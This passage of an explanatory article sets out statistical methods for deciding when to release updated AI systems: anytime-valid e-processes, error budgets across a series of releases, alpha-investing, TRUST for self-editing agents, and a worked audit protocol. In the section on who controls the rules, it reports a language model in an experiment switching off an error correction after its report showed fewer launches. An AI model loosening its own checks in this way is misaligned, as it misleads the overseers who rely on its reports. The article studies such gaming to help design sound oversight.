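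Cho and Sun tested the method on MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks. The model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote ten programs in succession for each task. The system had access to the results of 30 tests, and the researchers used 70 hidden tests to check whether a program was correct. For 30 of the 178 tasks, none of the ten programs was correct, so any release was an error.

| Stopping rule | Released on the 30 unsolved tasks | Released on the 148 solved tasks | Wrong among releases on solved tasks |
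|---|---|---|---|
| Model appears confident | 77% | 78% | 12.1% |
| Score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 2.9% |
| First p-value of at most 0.20 | 6.7% | 99% | 2.7% |
| First p-value of at most 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – |
| E-process, α = 0.20 | 3.3% | 80% | 0% |
| E-process, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| E-process, α = 0.05 | 0% | 74% | 0.9% |

No single score could give a p-value below 0.146, because 24 of the 170 deceptive failures had passed all the visible tests. A rule that required a single p-value of 0.10 or lower therefore never released anything. The e-process could combine several moderate results. On a task about Armstrong numbers, correct programs scored 100% on every attempt from the second onward, and the e-process's wealth passed 10 on the seventh.

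The same mechanism can accumulate false evidence. On a pattern-matching task, all ten programs were wrong, but each passed 96.7% of the visible tests. Each score gave a p-value of 0.216 and multiplied the wealth by 1.185, bringing it to 5.5 after ten attempts. This was below the threshold of 10, which Cho and Sun present as a success, but at that rate the wealth would have crossed 10 at the fourteenth attempt. With α = 0.20 the threshold is 5, and the wealth crosses it at the tenth attempt, which is when the table's one false release at that level occurred.

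The guarantee from Ville's inequality assumes that on a task the system cannot solve, its scores tend to be no higher than those of the collected failures, *whatever the earlier scores were*. A system that keeps submitting nearly the same wrong program violates this assumption, because its next score is predictable from the earlier ones. Cho and Sun show that if each p-value's distribution is off by at most $\epsilon$ and no multiplier exceeds $M$, the limit on the error rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1+M\epsilon)^T$ after $T$ attempts. With $M = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, ten attempts raise a 10% limit to 26%.

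### Choosing the test cases along the way

Testers often look for weaknesses by following up on recent failures. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that an e-process can remain valid when testers use earlier results to choose both which cases to test and when to stop. The paper defines a failure mode as a group of cases on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. The group must make up at least a given share of all cases, which was 5% in the paper's experiments.

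Their method tests two null hypotheses. The first is that the system has no failure mode, and rejecting it shows that the system is not robust. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget of cases, and rejecting it means the system has passed this audit. Only the second test puts the burden of proof on the system, as a release test should.

The auditor can move from one group to another and keep the wealth, because the claim that no failure mode exists covers every group, but the system has to stay the same. Suppose the threshold is 83% and the auditor bets that accuracy in some group is only 58%. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by $0.42/0.17$, or about 2.5, and each right answer multiplies it by $0.58/0.83$, or about 0.7. Four wrong answers in a row are enough for the wealth to reach 20. If the group's accuracy really is 58%, the auditor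 needs about 20 cases on average to get there.

These figures come from Zhou and colleagues' test of a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human readers' 88% of the time overall, and from 58% to 100% of the time across categories. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In a second experiment, with simulated weaknesses on science questions, an auditor who already knew which group was weak could detect the weakness with 15 to 25 cases.

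An auditor cannot declare a pass as quickly. Zhou and colleagues prove that until the auditor has used the whole budget, no valid test can detect a pass with a probability above its error rate, because the auditor might still find something. A pass also depends on how well the auditor searches. In the science experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failure mode, because they rarely looked where it occurred. Those passes were correct statements about the audits but would have been poor reasons to release the systems.

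### Repeated checks of a robot's control program

Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, measured what happens when an AI agent trains control programs for a robot and keeps checking whether a new version is better. Yu took the noise level from a real project on simulated household tasks, in which one version scored 63% in its first evaluation but averaged 56.5% over 1,200 attempts.

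Yu simulated 200,000 comparisons, with a look after every 100 attempts up to 1,200. The two versions were equally good in the simulations that measured false promotions, and the new version was 8 points better in those that measured power.

| Rule | False promotions | Power | Average attempts before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, new version at least 12 points ahead | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
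| Ordinary 5% paired test at every look | 16.1% | – | – |
| E-process | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture of bets on different effect sizes | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

Both betting methods kept the error rate far below 5%, and the second had much more power because it did not depend on a single guess about the size of the improvement.

Yu also found that testing both versions under the same conditions matters as much as the threshold. In the simulation, both versions started from identical situations, so an unusually easy or hard set affected them equally. When chance conditions instead favoured one version throughout an evaluation, the rate of false promotions rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%, even for the e-process. Its bets were no longer fair, because the conditions favoured the same version in every attempt. An AI developer could cause the same problem by running the incumbent and the candidate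 on different days with different versions of a tool.

Valid promotion tests did not lead to better choices in Yu's one trial with real training results, where the agent chose among eight successive versions of a program. The versions it chose with the e-process succeeded in 53.9% of held-out attempts on average, compared with 60% for the last version. The e-process also made 0.067 false promotions per run. This is above 0.05, but the error control applies to each comparison, so a run with several comparisons can exceed that rate.

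### The price of being able to stop at any time

An e-process can also test a fixed standard. In the running example, where the failure rate has to be below 5%, the developer can bet on a rate of 2%. Each success then multiplies the wealth by $0.98/0.95$, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by $0.02/0.05$, or 0.4. Without failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 97 tasks, and each failure adds about 30 to the number of successes needed. A system with a true failure rate of 2% takes about 250 tasks on average to reach 20.

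If the developer has only 400 tasks, an ordinary test at the end allows 12 failures. The betting test allows only 9 at that point, if the candidate hasn't already passed. Its limit is lower because the candidate could have passed at any of the 399 earlier points, whether or not anyone checked the results then.

When looks are few and planned, group-sequential tests are usually better because they divide the error budget among only those looks. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated clinical trials with 20 equally spaced looks and a 2.5% error rate. The group-sequential test detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the e-process. Both used about 140 patients per group on average, so the e-process did not make up for its lower power by stopping sooner. Under continuous monitoring, however, the e-process had more power.

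Comparisons with a single planned test show a similar loss. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed test with 2,676 observations had 95% power, while the anytime-valid test had 73% if the analyst looked only once, at the same sample size. The anytime-valid test could stop much earlier if the effect was larger than planned. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports that anytime-valid tests need a larger maximum sample than a fixed test for the same power, but their average sample was no larger.

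The gap can be much wider with a poorly matched e-process. In one comparison in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), an e-process had 44% power where the fixed test had 90%. The paper proposes stopping when the data so far predict the result of the planned fixed test strongly enough, which gave 91% power with a maximum sample about 2% larger. A developer who knows roughly how many tasks will be available may therefore avoid at least part of the power loss.

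The freedom to stop at any time is more useful when people can't keep to a schedule of looks. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) simulated 60,000 drug trials in which researchers took extra, unplanned looks using the cutoff for a single final test. Checking after every ten patients, from the hundredth onward, raised the false-positive rate to 20.9%, and checking after every patient raised it to 24.3%. An e-process checked after every update had a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

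Software companies face this situation when they send an update to a small random group of devices and watch for faults before releasing it to everyone. Lindon, a researcher at Netflix, recommends anytime-valid tests for this because the data arrive continuously and noticing a fault late harms users.

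## Which error rate should be controlled over a long series of releases?

A developer whose releases could do lasting harm has good reason to control the familywise error rate, the probability of making even one false release. For frequent updates that are easy to withdraw, controlling the *false discovery rate* is often more sensible. This is the expected share of releases that are false, counted as zero if there are no releases. Both rates cover the whole series, unlike PACE's 5% limit, which applies to each candidate separately.

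### What someone using the tenth release can conclude

Suppose a developer has made ten releases, each replacing the last, and someone starts using the tenth. A 5% limit means different things for that person depending on which error rate it applies to.

If the developer tests every candidate at the 5% level, a bad candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the share of releases that are bad also depends on the mix of candidates. In the 400-task test, if one candidate in twenty is good, with a 2% failure rate, and the rest are bad, with a 5% failure rate, about 42% of the releases are bad.

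With a 5% familywise limit, the developer has at most a 5% chance of ever making a false release. The chance that a tenth release happens and is bad is therefore also at most 5%. This is a strong assurance if the developer was almost certain to reach a tenth release, but if only one series in ten gets that far, up to half of those tenth releases could be bad.

A 5% false discovery rate limits only the average proportion of bad releases among the ten. The limit would still be met if the first nine were always good and the tenth were bad half the time, because $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.05$. The nine good releases improve the developer's average, but they don't help a user of the tenth release, which has replaced them.

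The familywise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal when every candidate is bad, because any release then makes the share of bad releases 100%. Once some releases are good, the false discovery rate is lower, so a method that controls it can use looser tests.

### The case for familywise control, and its price

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine controls the familywise rate, which here is the chance of *ever* adopting a change that brings no improvement. The method is named after Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data, so Wu and colleagues require a statistical test instead.

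Their reason is that each adopted change becomes the starting point for the next. A developer can usually restore an earlier version, but cannot recover the computing time spent building on a bad one. Some harms outside the company are also permanent, such as an attack that a released model made possible.

When every release must strictly improve on the incumbent by the same measure, familywise control also gives at least a 95% probability that all the releases are real improvements. In that case, the tenth release is better than each of the nine before it.

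However, each new candidate faces a stricter test than the last. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a modest improvement, one that wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent, when each test can use at most 512 comparisons. The levels follow the $1/(j(j+1))$ schedule. The last column gives the highest chance any valid test could achieve.

| Attempt | Level | Their betting test | Best possible test |
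|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at the full 5% | 0.05 | 29% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 24% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 15% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 5% | 15% |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 1% | 4% |

Statisticians call this loss of power *alpha-death*. Wu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, it eventually stops all releases. If a candidate's results are never more than $C$ times as likely as they would be for a bad candidate, its chance of passing look $j$ is at most $C\alpha_j$. The expected number of releases over an endless series is then at most $C\alpha$, even if every candidate is an improvement. With 512 comparisons, $C$ can be as large as $2^{512}$, which makes the bound too large to predict when releases will stop. A developer can also avoid this limit by using ever larger cohorts.

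Their simulations raise a different objection. They covered four settings, each with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. In at most 0.2% of runs, the Statistical Gödel Machine adopted a change that brought no improvement, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% of runs when each candidate was tested at the 5% level. But at least 98.7% of that reduction came from avoiding changes with no effect, and the 5% test adopted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. When even the larger available improvements were modest, the Statistical Gödel Machine also accepted fewer useful changes, about 0.3 per run against 1.3.

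In those settings, the extra strictness prevented almost no harm because the harmful changes were all clearly harmful, and even a lenient test caught nearly all of them. Familywise control could prevent more harm in a series with many candidates that are only slightly harmful.

Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a real image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three versions at different learning rates, chose the one that did best on development images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. In the first round, the candidate was right and the incumbent wrong on 3,941 draws, while the reverse was true on 954. The candidate passed at a level of 0.025.

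Wu and colleagues built the second candidate on the first. It had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but it won 401 draws and lost 405 on the test, so it failed. An ordinary 5% test would also have rejected it, so the run shows that the procedure works but not that it is better than testing each candidate separately. In the revised paper, they no longer count earlier results on two other tasks as certified, because the confidence bounds reported for those results were below zero.

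### Alpha-investing

In *Alpha-Investing* (2008), Foster and Stine proposed a way to keep testing without the levels shrinking forever. The developer starts with a small error budget, called wealth, loses some of it after each failed test and gains more after each pass.

In the version that deVadoss uses, a test at level $\alpha_j$ changes the wealth $W$ as follows:

$$W_j = \begin{cases} W_{j-1} + 0.05 & \text{if the candidate passes,}\\[4pt] W_{j-1} - \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

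The level can be at most $W_{j-1}/(1+W_{j-1})$, so that a failure never takes the wealth below zero. Suppose the developer starts with 0.0475, always risks half the current wealth and tests each candidate on 400 new tasks:

| Look | Wealth before | Level | Failures allowed | Result | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0232 | 11 | Fail | 0.0238 |
| 2 | 0.0238 | 0.0117 | 10 | Fail | 0.0119 |
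| 3 | 0.0119 | 0.0059 | 9 | Pass | 0.0619 |
| 4 | 0.0619 | 0.0300 | 11 | Pass | 0.1119 |
| 5 | 0.1119 | 0.0530 | 12 | Fail | 0.0559 |

The halving schedule would allow only 7 failures by the fifth look, but here the two releases have restored the level to slightly more than 5%.

To see why this is safe, let $R$ be the number of releases so far and $V$ the number of false ones, and consider

$$0.05R - V + 0.0475 - W.$$

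This quantity starts at zero. If a bad candidate passes, $0.05R$ and $W$ both rise by 0.05, which cancels out, and $V$ rises by 1, so the total falls by 1. If the bad candidate fails, the total rises by $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$. A conditionally valid test passes a bad candidate with probability at most $\alpha_j$, so the average change is at least

$$-\alpha_j + (1-\alpha_j)\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} = 0.$$

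A good candidate can never lower the total. Its average therefore stays at zero or above, and because the wealth is never negative,

$$E[V] \le 0.05\,\bigl(E[R] + 0.95\bigr).$$

Each release therefore allows another 0.05 false releases on average. If every candidate is bad, $R$ and $V$ are equal, so the inequality limits the average number of false releases to 0.05 and the familywise error to 5%. The familywise error can exceed 5% only if some candidates are good.

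The result limits the *marginal* false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false releases divided by the expected number of releases (plus 0.95 in this version). Foster and Stine describe this as a weaker criterion than the false discovery rate. Suppose half of all series contain a single bad release and the other half contain 19 good releases. Leaving out the 0.95, the marginal rate is $0.5/10$, or 5%, but the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of a series' releases that are bad, is 50%.

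A run of successes can also make the tests very lenient. After ten straight passes, the wealth in the example is 0.5475 and the next level is 0.21, so the eleventh candidate could fail 16 of its 400 tasks and still pass. Someone who used only that release would get little protection from the test, even though the average error rate over the whole series was controlled.

Later versions of alpha-investing let several tests share an error budget while they are running. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) combines alpha-investing with tests that are valid at any stopping time. When one experiment succeeds, others that are still collecting data can immediately use the error budget it adds.

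### A deployment that re-enters 24 times

deVadoss compared alpha-investing with halving and with a full 5% test at every re-entry, in the simulation of 24 rounds described earlier. Each method faced the same 5,000 simulated sequences. The table gives the results when every unacceptable system sat exactly on the 5% limit.

| Method | At least one false certification | False share of all certifications | Acceptable systems certified | Certifications per sequence |
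|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% | 3.6 |
| Full 5% test each time | 23.1% | 1.6% | 94% | 16.0 |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 2.7% | 92% | 15.9 |

Alpha-investing certified more than four times as many systems as halving did, and it kept the share of certifications that were false below 5%. A third of its sequences contained a false certification, but the method does not guarantee control of that rate.

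The full 5% test did better than alpha-investing in every column. Alpha-investing made more false certifications on the same data, so it must sometimes have used a level above 5%, which its rule allowed because most of the systems were good. Its advantage is that it uses a stricter level when good systems are rare. The full test stays at 5%, and in the earlier example with one good candidate in twenty, 42% of its releases were bad.

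Even when the unacceptable systems failed 8% of the time and almost never passed, halving certified only 21% of the acceptable systems, compared with 92% for alpha-investing and 94% for the full test. The result that favours strict control depends on systems that narrowly miss the standard being common. The study is synthetic, so it does not measure how often real companies submit such systems.

### TRUST and the false evolution rate

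Many methods for controlling the false discovery rate assume that the tests are independent, which is hard to justify when an AI agent uses its past results to design the next version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) avoids that assumption by using e-values. Its method, TRUST, selects which updates to keep when an agent edits its own prompts, memory, tools and workflow.

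TRUST limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted updates that lower the agent's average score by at least a margin $\varepsilon$. The null hypothesis for each update is that it causes a drop at least this large. With a margin of 10 points, accepting an update that lowers the average score by 9 points does not count as an error.

Before round $t$, let $B_t$ be the remaining budget and $R_{t-1}$ the number of updates accepted so far. TRUST chooses a fraction $\rho_t$ of the budget and sets

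$$\alpha_t = \min\{\alpha_{\max},\; \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1}+1)\}, \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t - \frac{\alpha_t}{R_{t-1}+1}.$$

The experiments used a budget of 0.30 over 30 rounds. Splitting it equally gives each round 0.01. The first test has a level of 0.01, so its e-process must reach 100 for the agent to accept the update. After four accepted updates, the level rises to 0.05 and the threshold falls to 20, unless the cap $\alpha_{\max}$ is below 0.05.

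A bad update accepted in round $t$ is one of at least $R_{t-1}+1$ accepted updates, so it adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to the final false share. The test accepts a bad update with probability at most $\alpha_t$, so the update's expected contribution is at most $\alpha_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$, which is the charge. The charges total at most 0.30, so the false evolution rate is also at most 0.30. This bounds the expected false share itself, which is a stronger result than alpha-investing's bound on a ratio of averages.

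A language model adjusts $\rho_t$ based on the history, giving promising updates more of the error budget. The guarantee holds even if these adjustments are poor, because TRUST fixes the level before running the test.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about reused tasks. Every round draws from the same pool of 200 validation tasks, and the agent may have used feedback on those tasks to design the update. TRUST therefore makes the test stricter in proportion to the chance that the next task is reused. It rescales score differences to run from 0 to 1, so the null hypothesis is that their average is at most $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. If the next task is certain to be reused, TRUST raises this limit by $\beta$.

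Gao and colleagues *assume* that a bad update's average on reused tasks, given the history, never exceeds the raised boundary. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.01$, this means that an update that is really 10 points worse can look no better than 8 points worse on those tasks. That two-point allowance is small compared with the result of the experiment with random variables by Dwork and colleagues, where reuse made a worthless classifier look 13 points better than it was. Gao and colleagues offer no way to determine $\beta$ from data, so the agent's developer has to judge how much the feedback reveals.

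The experiments tested TRUST on questions that combine facts from several documents (HotpotQA), reading comprehension with arithmetic (DROP) and programming problems (APPS), each with two language models. Each of the six combinations of model and benchmark was run five times, and 300 separate tasks were used to measure whether the updates really helped. The table gives averages over the combinations. "Greedy" accepts any update with a higher validation score, and the last two rows use different tests within the Statistical Gödel Machine.

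| Rule | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Improving updates accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

TRUST cut the share of inferior updates from 45.59% to 2.78% and ended with the largest gain. Inferior updates here include every accepted update that failed to improve the score, which is a stricter criterion than the theorem's. The theorem guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates will lose 10 points or more.

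PACE made slightly fewer false updates than TRUST, though it controls the error rate only for each separate test. The reported averages and standard errors imply that all of TRUST's false updates came from 2 of its 30 runs, and all of PACE's came from one run. Too few runs had false updates to rank the two methods on safety, and TRUST's advantage in final gain is also modest given only five runs per combination.

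Familywise control may not have caused the Statistical Gödel Machine's poor results. It required evidence that an update was a real improvement, while TRUST required only evidence that the update wasn't 10 points worse. The Hoeffding test also makes very weak assumptions, so it needs large effects. With a 5% budget, the $1/(j(j+1))$ schedule and all 200 tasks, it accepts an update only if the measured gain is above 19 points at the first attempt and 28 at the tenth. A more powerful test would have accepted more updates under the same familywise limit.

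Gao and colleagues also varied the settings on HotpotQA with one of the models. Without the correction for reused tasks, 23.3% of accepted updates were not improvements, compared with 10% at $\beta = 0.01$ and none at $\beta = 0.03$. The final score was 43.8% without the language model's advice and 44.9% with it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score.

### How small losses add up

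TRUST compares each update with the latest incumbent, so tolerated losses can accumulate. Five accepted updates that each lose 9 points would lower the score by 45 points, yet the false evolution rate would be zero. The guarantee does not rule out such a decline, though none occurred in the experiments, where the average fall from an earlier peak was at most 0.27 points in any of the six combinations.

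Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied the same problem after the US Food and Drug Administration outlined how companies could update medical software under a pre-approved plan.

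In the simulations, software sorted patients into two groups and was scored on sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that it detects) and specificity (the share without it that it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it lowered neither measure by more than 5 points and improved at least one. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures switched roles each time. Every update was acceptable, but every two updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty would lower both by 12.5 points.

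A policy that compared every update with the latest approved version consistently allowed this decline. Comparing updates only with the original version stops the software from falling far below its starting point, but the software can still lose everything it has gained since. In a second simulation, where the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, comparing only with the original performed about as badly as approving every update.

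Feng and colleagues instead required each update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version. The comparisons run from oldest to newest and stop at the first failure. Because an update must pass every comparison, each comparison can use the full level for that update. This requirement prevented the steady decline in the first simulation. In the second, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance, because it used looser levels and approved good updates sooner.

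Their first method is also a compromise between familywise control and a fresh budget for every update. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within any window of 15 time points, and a test's budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window. An infinite window would limit the chance of ever making a bad approval, but the budget would never become available again. With the 15-point window, ten windows in a row could contain two bad approvals in total, on average.

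A developer can also prevent the decline by testing each release against a fixed standard as well as against the incumbent. If the incumbent fails 2% of tasks and each release adds half a percentage point, the failure rate reaches 5.5% after seven releases, and a separate test against the 5% standard would probably reject the seventh. This protection works only while the tasks still represent actual use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these methods for controlling errors over a series guarantee their limits only if the data distribution stays the same.

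### Who holds the budget?

Limiting the error rate within one series of releases gives little protection if the developer can start a new series at will. If a firm divides one deployment into 20 series and gives each a 5% familywise error budget, the chance of at least one false release can reach 64%.

Controlling the false discovery rate separately for each deployment does not solve this. Suppose all the candidates in the 20 deployments are bad. Each deployment can still have a 5% chance of a release and meet its own limit. The firm then has a 64% chance of at least one release, and every release is bad, so its false discovery rate is 64%. Alpha-investing has the same weakness because every new account comes with its own starting wealth.

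A developer can also dilute the false discovery rate without splitting anything. If one of two releases is bad, the false share is 50%, but adding 18 trivial, harmless updates reduces it to 5%. Under TRUST, nine such updates, if accepted, could raise the level of the next test from 0.01 to 0.10, unless the cap prevents it. Feng and colleagues noticed that a company could inflate its count by switching back and forth between two acceptable versions. Their second method therefore adds to the error budget only when a version proves *better* than the last version that met this requirement.

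The single firm-wide budget that deVadoss proposes would close this gap, and the firm could allocate most of it where it knows a certificate is most valuable. deVadoss suggests that app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers could enforce the budget by demanding the certification record before doing business with the firm.

The proposal would put large firms at a disadvantage. A company with 100 products and a 5% budget could give each product only 0.05% on average, so it would need larger cohorts than 100 separate companies selling the same products, each with its own 5% budget. Those companies could together make five false releases on average within their limits. The public gains little from treating the two cases differently, unless a large firm's mistakes reach more people. A regulator could instead set the budget by the number of users or the possible harm, but would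 still have to decide which error rate to limit. According to deVadoss, the European Union's AI Act does not state what share of certified systems may be unacceptable.

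## What must be fixed before the first look, and what does the budget not cover?

Before the first look, the developer has to fix the claim, the source of the tasks, the pass marks, how broken runs are treated and who holds the unused cohorts. The error budget then limits false releases caused by luck in drawing the tasks. It does not protect against an error that all the cohorts share, such as a grader that misses failures.

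### A protocol for four looks

The protocol below applies to the running example, with 400 new tasks at each look. The *custodian* is someone who does not help build the system, such as an outside auditor.

1. The claim is that the candidate fails fewer than 5% of the tasks customers will give it in the six months after release. A written guide defines a failure.
2. The total error budget is 0.05. It limits the chance of even one false release, and it covers every version of the product for twelve months, whatever the version's name.
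3. The custodian draws 1,600 tasks at random from the past three months of customer requests, a pool of at least a million, and divides them at random into four cohorts. The custodian decides how to grade ambiguous tasks before the first run.
4. The custodian stores the cohorts where the developers cannot read them and opens one at each look. If a cohort is more than six months old by then, the custodian replaces it with a new draw.
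5. Before each look, the developer files a digital fingerprint of the frozen candidate, a code that changes if anyone alters the model, prompts, tools, memory or resource limits. The custodian runs the candidate once on each task, and nobody sees a partial count.
6. The candidate passes with at most 10 failures at looks 1 to 3 and at most 11 at look 4.
7. A run is invalid only if the custodian's own equipment failed. The custodian decides this from the equipment logs, before grading, and repeats the run once. If the repeat is also invalid, it counts as a failure. Crashes and time-outs caused by the candidate always count as failures.
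8. After a failed look, the developers receive all 400 tasks with the candidate's answers and grades. They learn nothing about the unopened cohorts.
9. After a pass, the developer may release the version with the filed fingerprint and no other. A later version uses the next look, not a new budget.
10. When the four looks are over, any extra look can use only the error still left in the budget. Once that is gone, the incumbent stays in use until the twelve months end.
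11. Every amendment goes into a dated log that records which results people had already seen. It applies only to cohorts that nobody has opened.

The pass marks come from the exact binomial test:

| Look | Failures allowed | Largest chance of a false release | Running total | Pass rate of a 2% system | Pass rate of a 3% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0094 | 82% | 34% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0188 | 82% | 34% |
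| 3 | 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0282 | 82% | 34% |
| 4 | 11 | 0.0190 | 0.0472 | 89% | 46% |

An equal split gives each look 0.0125, but allowing 10 failures uses only 0.0094. The unused amounts from the first three looks are enough to allow an eleventh failure at the last look, with 0.0028 left over.

The developers can see everything from a used cohort because the next candidate will face different tasks. With a single reused test set, the custodian would have to withhold everything except the decision. The yearly renewal in clause 2 is a separate choice, which makes the 5% limit apply to each year rather than to the product's whole life.

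Clause 7 is strict because runs may not break at random. Xu and colleagues point out that whether data are missing can depend on an experiment's outcome, and they count attempted and valid experiments separately. Counting an unresolved run as a failure can only make a pass harder, so it never raises the chance of a false release. Without the repeat, though, if 1% of runs broke for unrelated reasons, a system with a 2% failure rate would appear to fail about 3% of the time, and its chance of passing the first look would fall from 82% to about 34%.

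It can be hard to tell a broken run from a failed one. In *When the harness decides success* (2026), a preregistered study of an AI model playing games, three runs ended because the model's reasoning used up the 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) allowed for a summary, and the summary came back empty four times in a row. The researchers raised the limit to 65,536 and gave one game a replacement run, but three of the eight runs that counted in the two affected conditions had used the old limit. Under the protocol above, the runs that ended this way would be failures, because the limit is part of the frozen candidate. The study's table of deviations is a good model for the log in clause 11, because the researchers date each change and acknowledge that they chose to shorten the study after they knew some of the results.

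Someone other than the developer should control the rules, because developers have a reason to loosen them. In one run of Sun and colleagues' shopping-app experiment, the language model acting as developer turned on a correction for daily looks, then turned it off after its performance report showed far fewer launches.

### Which runs count as looks

A run counts as a look if a good enough result could have led to a release, even if the developer called it a pilot, a demonstration or a quick check, and even if the result was bad. Before each run, the developer can ask whether a perfect score might lead to a release. If so, the run needs a pass mark and a share of the error budget.

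Suppose an engineer tries the candidate on 100 fresh tasks, and a manager has agreed to release it if it fails none of them. A borderline system passes all 100 tasks 0.6% of the time. This single informal run raises the planned total from 0.0472 to 0.0531, over the limit.

Partial counts, repeat runs with new random seeds and trials with a few customers are looks if they meet the same condition. The developer has to classify each run beforehand, because a developer who has seen a poor result is tempted to call the run a pilot.

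*Late but Valuable* (2026), a paper on how deadlines affect the value of AI reasoning, lists 408 pilot model calls separately from the 6,724 calls in the main run of one study. The researchers also planned a second, larger cohort while the software still hid the first cohort's outcomes. They acknowledge that controlling the error within each study does not cover the choices they made across studies. Similarly, if a developer runs several release protocols for one product, controlling the error within each protocol does not cover the choices made across them.

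An informal run can also spoil a cohort. *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) tests a method for deciding when an AI system should stop ordering medical tests and give a diagnosis. Its exact binomial tests would give a valid guarantee on fresh patients, but Wu and Rus had already seen the test patients' correct diagnoses during earlier development, so they call their results exploratory. Freezing the method afterwards prevented further tuning, but a guarantee would still require a new cohort. In the four-look protocol, a reserved cohort becomes development data once an engineer opens it, even to run only a few tasks.

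### A fifth look, a faulty grader and a changed version

Suppose four candidates have failed and the engineers believe a fifth is good. The protocol allows an unplanned fifth look, but only with the 0.0028 left in the error budget. On 400 new tasks, the candidate may fail at most 8, and a system with a 2% failure rate would pass 59% of the time. On 800, it may fail at most 23, and the same system would pass more than 95% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of tasks before the custodian draws them.

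If the developer reused the fourth look's pass mark of 11 failures, the total error probability would rise to 0.0663. With an ordinary 5% test, which allows 12 failures, it would rise to 0.0827. Recording the excess in an amendment would not reduce it.

Suppose the first candidate had 14 failures and the second had 12. After the second look, the developers discover that the grading program rejects correct answers that contain dates in an unusual format. Fixing the bug lowers the second count to 9, which would have been a pass.

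The protocol lets the failure stand rather than accepting the corrected count, because developers search for grading errors much harder after a failure than after a pass. That favours the candidate in the same way as reviewing only its failed tasks. There is still a reasonable case for accepting the corrected count, since a borderline system has no more than a 0.94% chance of 10 or fewer real failures if the program's only mistake was to reject correct answers and the correction is complete. Under the protocol, the custodian corrects the program, checks it on the two used cohorts and logs the change, and the candidate can try again at look three.

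A bug that made the program overlook real failures does more damage, because a bad candidate's chance of passing the first two looks was then higher than the budget allowed. Neither candidate passed, so no false release occurred, but the developer can no longer claim a 5% limit for the whole series. The remaining looks keep their own levels once the grader is corrected. If a candidate had passed with the faulty grader, the custodian would suspend its release until it passed another look.

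If the engineers rewrite the prompt after the second failure and submit the system under the same version number, its fingerprint will no longer match. The custodian then treats it as a new candidate, and the pass mark at look three stays the same.

The change is more serious if it comes after a pass. The altered version has not passed any test, so the budget does not limit the chance that it is bad. The developer has to restore the version that passed, or the incumbent, and submit the altered one for the next look. deVadoss suggests that the hosting platform, rather than the developer, should compare the fingerprints. The comparison finds only changes in the listed parts. For example, it would miss an outside supplier's change to a search tool if the fingerprint recorded only the tool's name.

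### What developers and regulators publish

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main text does not set an error level, a number of permitted attempts or a rule for retesting. It calls for strong arguments that the risk of catastrophe is low, but Anthropic says in it that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final determination, and an outside party reviews compliance with the policy's procedures about once a year.

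Anthropic's policy also requires public risk reports every three to six months, with evaluation results for publicly deployed models and certain riskier models in internal use. The reports need not include a version that Anthropic tested and dropped without deploying, so readers could not rely on them to count failed attempts.

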